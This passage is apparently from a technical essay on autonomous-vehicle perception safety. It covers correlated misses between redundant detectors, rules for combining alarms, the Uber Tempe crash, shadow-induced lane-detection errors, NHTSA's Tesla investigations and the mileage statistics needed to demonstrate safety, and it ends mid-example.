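Engineers often justify a second detector by multiplying error rates. If each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if one detector's misses tend to coincide with the other's, the general formula for two detectors with the same miss rate *p* is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

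Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss the same obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.4 | About 1 in 2,500 |

When misses are rare, the correlation between two detectors' misses is roughly the chance that the second misses an obstacle that the first has missed. Even a correlation as low as 0.1 means that the second detector fails on about one in ten of the obstacles that the car needs it to catch.

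*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses an approximate version of this formula to show that testing two detectors separately does not reduce the total amount of test data needed. Proving directly that a system misses only one obstacle in a million takes about 3 million test obstacles with no misses. Proving that each of two detectors misses only one in a thousand takes a few thousand. But these results establish a combined miss rate of about one in a million only if the correlation between the detectors' errors is also around one in a thousand, and showing that takes roughly 3 to 4 million observations.

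They also trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured how far their errors coincided. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was about 0.71. Using different designs barely changed it, but training the networks on separate images lowered it to 0.58 and made them slightly less accurate. These were small networks doing a simple task with a single kind of image, so the correlations are weak evidence about a lidar and a camera. The finding that training data mattered more than design is more relevant to Stanley.

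Stanley's camera software got its labels from the lasers, which is a closer link than shared data. Two networks trained on the same correct labels may happen to have difficulty with the same cases. But when Stanley's lasers missed a rock in the patch, the software trained the colour model to classify the rock as road. The laser error could then cause a camera error on exactly the obstacles where an independent check would have been most useful.

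The camera still provided some independent information. If the colour model was sound, it could detect a green bush at 40 m, before the lasers had measured it. The two detectors were most dependent on each other at close range and for objects that were hard to detect with lasers.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends training separate sensor channels on independent datasets to support the claim that they fail independently. Engineers can also look for a common cause, such as heavy rain, and estimate the failure rates with and without it. But this works only for causes they have thought of, and the framework acknowledges that serious failures are too rare to estimate the remaining dependence well.

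### Measured camera and lidar misses

For ordinary misses, which are much more common, researchers can measure the dependence directly. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The first four columns below come from their counts, and the last two are calculated with the formula for two detectors with different miss rates.

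| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two detectors' misses are correlated at every distance, even though the detectors use different sensors and ran separately. This is partly because some objects are hard for both. A distant pedestrian behind a parked car, for example, takes up few pixels and returns few laser points. Shared difficulty also explains part of the overall figure of 0.40, which combines near objects that both detectors usually find with far ones that both usually miss.

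The correlation is much lower close to the car, but it still matters. Within 10 m, the camera detector missed 18.7% of all objects but a third of the objects that the lidar detector missed.

The miss rates are high partly because they include distant and partly hidden objects, and an object that a detector found but placed badly could also count as missed. They therefore don't measure how often a self-driving car would fail to notice something in its way. A correlation measured where misses are common may not hold for misses that happen once in a thousand. It could be higher if the rarest misses happen in conditions that defeat both sensors, or lower if each sensor has its own unusual faults. The study has no labels for lighting, so it can't show whether shadows make the two detectors fail together.

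The two sensors do complement each other for small objects. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Objects found only by the camera were most common between 10 and 30 m, where Cao and colleagues think laser points become sparse but the image is still sharp. Stanley's training patch lay at about that distance, so a camera program trained on another source might have detected some of the low rocks that Stanley's lasers missed there. But Stanley's camera program learned from the lasers that such ground was road.

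Two detectors can also fail together because of a fault in something they share. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) group the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine several causes. They have released a toolkit with 94 ways to add artificial faults to recorded data, partly because earlier studies paid little attention to combinations. If the software misjudges the angle between a camera and a lidar, for example, it will match good laser readings with the wrong pixels. In a car like Stanley, the colour model could then learn from the verge instead of the road, even though both sensors are working properly.

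### Three rules for combining alarms

Once a car has two detectors, its designers have to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose each detector misses 1 real obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 clear stretches of road, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Real obstacles missed | Clear stretches that cause braking |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
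| Either detector can brake | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both must agree | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The second can cancel the first's alarms | About 1 in 830 | 1 in 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 between the detectors' errors would worsen both one-in-a-million figures to about 1 in 10,000, while hardly changing the 1-in-500 figures. Correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of adding a second detector but very little of the drawback.

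A car that brakes when either detector reports an obstacle misses the fewest obstacles, but it also brakes for both detectors' false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many of these, because clear road is far more common than obstacles. Stanley's course contained about 9,700 stretches the length of its laser map, so a rate of 1 in 500 would have meant about 19 false alarms during the race. On a busy road, each could cause a rear-end collision.

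If both detectors must report an obstacle before the car reacts, false alarms almost disappear, but the car misses every obstacle that either detector misses. Adding a detector under this rule therefore makes a collision more likely.

The last row assumes that the second detector can cancel an alarm only when it is confident that the road is clear. It also assumes that the detector is confidently wrong about 1 real obstacle in 5,000 and correctly cancels nine out of ten false alarms. Under those assumptions, cancelling works quite well. Cancelling becomes much more dangerous if the software treats the absence of a detection as confidence that the road is clear. A second detector that was blind or had stopped running would then cancel every alarm, whereas under the either-can-brake rule the car would still have one working detector.

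With three detectors, a majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms. If the errors are independent, two or more of the three will miss the same obstacle about 3 times in a million, and false alarms will be just as rare. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.1, the miss rate rises to somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 3,300, depending on how often all three fail together.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs in which a separate safety channel checks the main driving software. A single safety channel can catch the main software's perception errors only if it doesn't make the same errors at the same time, and its own false alarms can interrupt normal driving. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several learned models vote on the main description of the scene, and a separate path that uses no learning can take over from them. That should help against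 errors the learned models share, but not against a mud-covered sensor that both paths use.

Either the lasers or the camera could slow Stanley, but only the laser map could make it swerve. Neither program could directly cancel the other's warnings, but the lasers could cancel the camera's indirectly, because when they labelled a patch of ground as clear, the camera software stopped rejecting ground of that colour. A diagram of the race-day software would not show this influence, because the two maps would appear separate.

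### How a rule against false alarms worked in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own driving system, with a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the system had done from its logs:

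| Seconds before impact | Object classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
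| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated her as a new object, which it assumed was standing still or travelling along its lane. A few consecutive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, however the software classified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

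At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had added a rule called action suppression. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the system delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the rule because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

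The system gave the operator no alert when the one-second period began. She had spent about five seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The system sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Judging from the logs, the earlier mistakes seem to have contributed more to her death than the one-second delay did. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

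If Uber had only removed the delay, the system still would not have used maximum braking. It did that only when it could prevent a collision entirely, and by then it no longer could. The car would have sounded its alert a second earlier and started to slow gradually. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m from the woman and needed about 42 m to stop within its own limits, so it could still have stopped if the software had kept her earlier positions and predicted her path correctly at that point.

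Uber's action suppression cancelled alarms by having the same system check itself one second later, instead of using a second detector. This removed false alarms caused by momentary glitches, but not those caused by persistent mistakes, such as classifying steam as a solid object. It also delayed the response to every real emergency by the full second, in which a car at 43 mph travels about 19 m. Stanley's probabilistic test also delayed some detections to avoid phantoms, but the delay depended on how unreliable the readings were, while Uber's was the same for doubtful and certain detections.

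The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which might have served as an independent second detector, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the computer was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between braking commands from two systems. Without a way to handle both sets of commands, the car could not follow the rule that either detector can brake.

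Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the successful cases, the car slowed just enough for her to walk clear. This is strong evidence that a second braking system could have helped, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began, 1.4 seconds before impact.

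NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes Uber made after the crash. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when that would only make a crash less severe. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³, and had the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also moved its radars to another frequency, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and worked with Volvo on a rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

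That test shows that the changes fixed the failure in this crash, which the engineers already knew about. Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But when Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. The Tempe vehicle had been allowed to drive at 45 mph, where a car needs more than three times the distance to stop than it does at 25 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to decide whether an object is real from much further away, where both cameras and lidars make more mistakes.

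## Shadows and false alarms in present-day driving systems

Present-day cars mostly find lanes and obstacles with neural networks, which learn from far more images than Stanley's colour model did and do not depend on one average road colour. Shadows can still mislead them. A network can mistake a shadow's edge for a lane line, a kerb or an object, and it can miss a real object in the shadow.

A painted lane line is long, narrow and different in brightness from the road around it, and so are many shadows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who simulated several kinds in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), point out that the light between the bars of a railing can be as deceptive as the shadow, because it has the colour of white paint. If the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon and shines across the road, a gap of height *h* between two thin horizontal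 bars lets through a strip of light of width

*h* ÷ tan *θ*

With the sun at 20 degrees, a 5 cm gap produces a strip about 14 cm wide, close to the width of an ordinary lane line. At 60 degrees the strip is only 3 cm wide. A car that passes the railing safely every day at noon could therefore still mistake the strip for a lane line one evening and follow it.

Shade hides objects by shrinking differences in brightness. Suppose a camera records sunlit road as 180 and a dark coat as 30, on a scale up to 255. In shade with a tenth of the light, the same exposure records them as 18 and 3. The road is still six times brighter than the coat, but the difference has dropped from 150 to 15, and some of that may be lost in the sensor's noise. Cameras that combine several exposures reduce this problem.

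### Lane detectors with and without shadows

Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They then changed the brightness and angle of the simulated light to cast shadows from streetlights, fences, railings and wires, and compared 6,441 shadowed images with 2,051 images of the unaltered scenes. None of the training images contained these added shadows.

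In the table, accuracy is the percentage of points on the real lane lines that a detector placed within 20 pixels of their true position. The F1 score is based on whole lines, and a line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are right. Both missed lines and false detections lower the score.

| Lane detector | Accuracy, no added shadow | Accuracy, shadow | F1, no added shadow | F1, shadow |
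|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 86.1 | 79.5 | 60.4 | 48.2 |
| UFLD | 74.0 | 67.7 | 36.3 | 26.2 |
| BezierLaneNet | 78.3 | 68.8 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| GANet | 93.0 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| SCNN | 70.3 | 65.4 | 49.4 | 34.9 |
| LaneFormer | 93.4 | 86.2 | 90.2 | 76.4 |
| CLRNet | 91.2 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 74.4 |

Shadows lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, more than road damage, traffic or reflections did. The paper's abstract gives 7.2 points as the maximum, but GANet's accuracy fell by 9.6. Reflections lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points, slightly more than the 12.8 for shadows.

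SCNN lost the fewest points of accuracy, but it was already the least accurate. The shadows raised the share of lane points it misplaced from about 30% to 35%. For GANet, one of the best detectors, that share more than doubled, from 7% to 17%.

The F1 score does not show which kind of error increased. A detector that mistakes a shadow for the paint reports a false line and misses the real one, while a detector that loses the paint in the dark only misses the real one. For a car that steers by the detected lines, following a false line is probably worse than finding none, since software can alert the driver when a line is missing.

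These results probably overstate the effect on a production car, whose training data would include plenty of ordinary shadows. The averages also depend on how many severe scenes the designers included, because across all the disturbances they tested, accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19.1 at the most severe. The simulator approximates real roads reasonably well but not perfectly. LaneATT scored 5 to 7 F1 points lower on three real-image datasets when trained only on simulated images than when trained on those datasets.

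Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such errors affect steering. LMDrive, a driving system built around a language model, drifted more than 28.5 cm within 2.5 seconds 77.5% of the time in disturbed scenes and 11.25% of the time in normal ones. In a scene with railing shadows, it crashed at the side of the road. A small robot that steered by camera around a tabletop course completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions, but only 9 of 40 with shadows or fake road damage. Both sets of totals mix shadows with other disturbances. The robot is also a poor model of a production car, since it failed a fifth of its runs on a clear course.

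The same group asked four vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, to describe the road and choose actions. Shadows lowered their average score by only 0.6 points out of 100. But LMDrive, a related kind of system, crashed beside the railing, so a model that answers questions about a shadowed road well may still steer badly on one.

*All-Optical Segmentation via Diffractive Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that processes images with layers that bend light. It detected lane markings effectively, but it also wrongly identified tree shadows as lane markings under a clear noon sun, and reflections on the road as lane markings at a rainy sunset.

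Earlier research on shadows focused on deliberate attacks. In 2022 Yiqi Zhong and colleagues used shadows to make neural networks misread traffic signs. Because they searched for shapes that would cause errors, their results provide little evidence of how often ordinary shadows cause misreadings.

Comparable measurements are harder to find for object detection, depth estimation (predicting how far away each pixel is) and occupancy (predicting which small blocks of space around the car contain something). These tasks matter most for unnecessary braking. Zhang and colleagues leave three-dimensional object detection to future work. Tests of depth estimation often sort images by general lighting rather than by shadow. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), for example, reports depth errors separately for normal light, night and rain. A sunny road with a hard shadow across it would presumably count as normal,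 the category in which every method did best. The good average for that category would hide any errors the shadow caused.

### Unexpected braking

Many Tesla drivers have reported sudden braking on sunny, shadowed roads. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of cars that slowed for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. When the agency closed the file on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, but no crashes.

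The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint as a car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. In many complaints, drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but it does not name shadows, or anything else on the road, as the trigger.

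The drivers may still have been right. But suppose that 60% of complaints mention shadows, and that shadows also lie across 60% of the roads where people use cruise control in sunny weather. The complaints would then give no reason to blame shadows. To find out whether shadows were the cause, investigators would need to know how often the same cars crossed similar shadows without braking, which drivers do not report.

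Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but publicity also affected the numbers, since complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. The document closing the investigation gives no figures for missed obstacles before and after the updates, so the fall in complaints could have come from better perception, a higher threshold for braking, or both.

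NHTSA closed the file because the demonstrated hazard was low. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed gets about 7 m closer. That is manageable at a two-second gap, which is about 63 m at 70 mph, but not for someone driving very close behind. The agency added that closing the file did not rule out a safety defect.

That caveat matters for two later crashes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that both involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public reports do not show whether a phantom obstacle, a driver or something else stopped the cars.

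### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other Tesla investigation concerns missed obstacles. It covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras but requires a driver to supervise it. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 over four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency decides on an outcome.

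NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened a new stage of the agency's investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and the document adds six more incidents for analysis. The alleged defect is in a run-time monitor, a separate check that should detect when the cameras are no longer reliable and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

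Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla undercounted crashes, because gaps in the company's data and labels prevented it from identifying them consistently.

Neither file contains an official finding that cast shadows caused false braking or a crash. The second was unlikely to produce one because of how it defines reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines it as a condition the car cannot clear, such as "airborne obscurants or light sources" that prevent it from classifying what is ahead. A tree's shadow is neither an obscurant nor a light source, so a crash in which shade hid a pedestrian might not count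 as a reduced-visibility crash.

The letter connects the two kinds of error by asking Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking related to poor visibility, with counts of true and false detections and any resulting change in missed ones. Those numbers could show whether reducing false braking made the system miss more obstacles. The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The engineering analysis appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall.

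### Better training and better images

The most direct remedy is to train the network on more of the images it handles poorly. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that picks out images on which a lane detector scores below average, finds patches where the network's attention does not match the true lanes, and pastes those patches into other training images. Disturbances had lowered the accuracy of two detectors by about 4.9 points. The method raised their accuracy in disturbed scenes by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 points for existing training methods.

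That is a large share of the loss, but lane accuracy does not show how obstacle detection would change. A network that learns to ignore dark shapes on the road may report fewer phantom obstacles but also miss a black tyre. To measure both effects, engineers could film each shadow twice, once on empty road and once with a dark object inside it.

Artificial shadows make such training cheaper, but they have to fall in the right places. *ShadowCast* (2026) adds them to aerial photographs by shifting the outlines of tall objects across the ground. Some are too short because the method uses the same range of shifts for objects of every height. Neighbouring shadows can also cause it to place a shadow in the wrong direction. A driving network trained on images with similar mistakes might handle artificial shadows well but real ones badly.

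Another approach is to correct the image before the network uses it. The method in *Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* (2025) treats a pixel as shadow if it is darker than the image's average and its luminance is no higher than 165. Like Stanley's shadow rule, it uses a hand-set brightness threshold, but its detection step does not test for blue light. In the earlier colour example, both the dark rock and the green bush would count as shadow in any image with an average brightness above 120. The software would then adjust them along with the real shade, which might make them easier to detect or harder to distinguish from the road.

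Researchers who detect shadows for other purposes know this problem well. *SARU* (2026), which removes shadows from aerial images, calls mistaking dark vehicles for shadow a common pitfall. Such mistakes are most likely in the darkest parts of an image, so *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (2026) scores methods separately on the darkest fifth of each image's pixels. *SARU* also runs a vehicle detector on the corrected images, which is a more useful test for driving than checking whether they look natural.

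Adjusting the camera before it takes the picture avoids having to decide what is shadow. *ADEPT* (2026) describes a controller that chooses camera settings to suit a depth-estimation network. Compared with ordinary automatic exposure, it reduced the average depth error in three brightly lit scenes from 7.2% to 4.8%, from 7.9% to 6.7%, and from 7.1% to 6.8%. Better exposure can capture detail that later correction cannot recover, so it should reduce missed obstacles without making the network ignore anything. But these tests varied the overall light, not cast shadows, and average depth error does not measure how many obstacles were missed or falsely detected.

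### What lidar and radar add

Shade barely affects a lidar's distance readings, but they cannot reveal a painted line because it has no height. Software can instead detect the line from the strength of the returned pulse, since paint reflects more of it than asphalt does. *Cyclops* (2026) trained copies of LaneATT on camera images and on images made from lidar pulse strength. The camera version was the most accurate in bright light, at 96.5%, but fell to 71.2% in near darkness. The lidar version stayed between 93.3% and 96.1% throughout. It should resist cast shadows too, but the experiment varied only the general light level.

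Lidar also produces false detections. Spray from tyres reflects the pulses, and a dense plume can look like a solid object following the vehicle. Glass can act as a mirror. If a pulse travels 15 m to a shop window and another 10 m to a parked car before returning the same way, the software places a car 25 m away, behind the glass. Very reflective signs can return enough light to spill into neighbouring measurements, making the signs appear larger than they are.

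Wet roads also leave gaps in the readings, as puddles did for Stanley's lasers. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* reports that wet asphalt returns fewer valid lidar points.

Radar works through fog and dust much better than a camera, and measures the speed of a vehicle ahead directly. But many car radars measure height poorly, so a bridge or an overhead sign can look like a stopped vehicle. To avoid these false alarms, designers have often made the software discount stationary radar returns, which also makes the car less likely to brake for a vehicle that really has stopped.

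These weaknesses support part of the camera-only developers' case. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). He added that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks. A second sensor adds false alarms if it can brake the car by itself, and it helps less if both sensors tend to miss the same things. Reports of unexpected braking also fell to a few a year without Tesla bringing radar back, which suggests that better software could fix much of the problem.

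The comparison with people, who also drive by sight, is weaker. People crash in glare and fog too, and a careful driver who cannot see slows down. The cars in NHTSA's nine crashes apparently did not detect soon enough that their cameras had become unreliable. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had eliminated the effect of glare by reading light counts directly from the sensor, but NHTSA did not know when the update had reached cars or which ones had it. The agency has also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone proves nothing, but the agency considers the document relevant to the limits of camera-only driving.

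The case for relying on cameras alone is stronger for shadows than for fog or dust. Shaded ground still reflects some light, which a better camera or a better-trained network may be able to use, and radar could not detect a painted line there. Thick dust can block the light completely. A camera-only car then has to slow down or hand over control, and its monitor must detect the dust early enough for it to do so.

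## What can be inferred about failures not yet seen

Engineers can build a monitor for dust or glare because they know both cause trouble. For causes nobody has encountered yet, the main evidence is the distance a car has driven without failing. Stanley's record is small enough to analyze by hand.

By July 2005 Stanley was averaging 20 miles between failures that forced a human driver to step in, up from about 1 mile the previous December. A car that fails every 20 miles on average would finish a 132-mile course about once in 735 attempts. Stanley then drove 418 miles without a failure, up to the qualifying event. At July's failure rate, the chance of this was less than one in a billion, so the improvement was real, though its size is much harder to estimate.

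### What 418 clean miles can show

Suppose that failures happen at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, independently of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then

*e*^(−*λn*)

To find the worst rate that still fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for *λ*:

*λ* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 418 miles, *λ* comes to about 0.0072 failures per mile, or one every 140 miles. A car with that rate would complete a 132-mile course only 39% of the time. The "95% confidence" in this bound means that any car worse than one failure in 140 miles would have had less than a 5% chance of producing Stanley's record. The bound is a lower limit, so Stanley may have been far better. A less demanding confidence level gives a more cheerful answer from the same data:

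| Confidence | Lower limit on mean distance between failures | Chance of finishing the race at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 603 miles | 80% |
| 75% | 302 miles | 65% |
| 95% | 140 miles | 39% |
| 99% | 91 miles | 23% |

The team would have needed about 3,750 miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that Stanley had at least a 90% chance of finishing. The car had driven itself a little over 1,200 miles in total by then.

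Even the 140-mile figure depends on the test miles being like the race miles. The race course was secret, so the team tested on the 2004 course and at a proving ground in Arizona. A single run on a repeating course supplied 200 of the 418 miles. If a lap was 20 miles long (an invented figure) and repeating it taught the team nothing, Stanley had the equivalent of 238 clean miles. The limit then falls to 79 miles, and the chance of finishing falls to 19%.

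The calculation also assumes that the team did not decide when to stop counting by looking at the results. A car that fails every 140 miles on average will eventually drive 418 miles without a failure, after an average of about 2,650 miles of driving. A team that keeps testing until it gets such a run has learned less than the formula suggests.

### What race day added

Thrun and colleagues report that Stanley's stream of laser data stalled 17 times during the race, for between 300 and 1,100 milliseconds. The software then put wrong time stamps on the readings and added phantom obstacles to the map. Four of the stalls led to significant swerves. At mile 22.37 Stanley drove briefly onto a berm, and on another occasion it swerved on an open lake bed with no obstacles. Stanley still finished the race, so by the team's own measure it had no failure.

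The learned settings allowed for drift in the pose estimate but not for late data. The algorithm had chosen them from logs in which the time stamps were presumably sound, so the 0.002% rate of phantom cells on the test recordings did not indicate how often they would appear over the miles where data arrived late.

The stalls don't fit a constant rate either. Nearly all happened between miles 22 and 35, and the only one after mile 37.85, at mile 120.66, had no visible effect on the driving. At a rate of four swerves in 132 miles, the team would have expected about 13 during its 418 clean miles and could hardly have overlooked them. So something about race day probably set the stalls off, although the cause given in Zitnick's slides is only a guess.

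Thrun and colleagues say that Stanley was never in jeopardy because the berm was drivable, but it was partly luck that the stalls occurred there. They think that at many points in Beer Bottle Pass, near the end of the course, driving only 66 cm further left could have ended the run. One swerve earlier in the race had taken Stanley 10.7 m from the centre of DARPA's corridor.

The number of human interventions depends partly on how nervous the driver is. With a person on board, Stanley's swerve onto the berm might well have counted as a failure, because a nervous driver would have grabbed the wheel.

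### The same sum for road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, averaging 25 mph day and night, about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

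Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million clean miles would be enough for them. But driverless cars do crash, often through no fault of their own, and each death raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety this way before release. One critic, apparently Derek Jones, asked in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The point about fleet size is fair, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released them. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) defended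 the RAND argument as a straightforward inference for a system that does not change and that people go on using in the same way, though that condition is the main source of difficulty.

Real fleets have now reached the distances in the table. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from about 220.6 million three months earlier. At that rate, it must have passed 275 million within about a week of the June count. This does not complete RAND's test, because Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and we cannot assume there were none. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would show only that the cars are roughly no worse than the average American driver of 2013.

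For less extreme harm, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and found 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

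The robotaxis' advantage over human drivers varied by city. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), it ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did. A single national figure would hide these differences. The abstract of the institute's paper, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the driverless vehicles studied.

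A crash rate covers every kind of failure that happened in the miles measured, including kinds that no engineer had anticipated and that a list of known hazards would therefore miss. But engineers can't tell from the rate how much of the remaining risk comes from kinds of failure they have never seen.

### Estimating the share of failures that will be new

The probability that the next failure is of a type not yet observed is called the missing mass. An estimate of it is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures observed. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate during the Second World War, while trying to break the Enigma cipher.

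Suppose that engineers have logged 40 failures of a test car and sorted them by type:

| Times each type appeared | Number of types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

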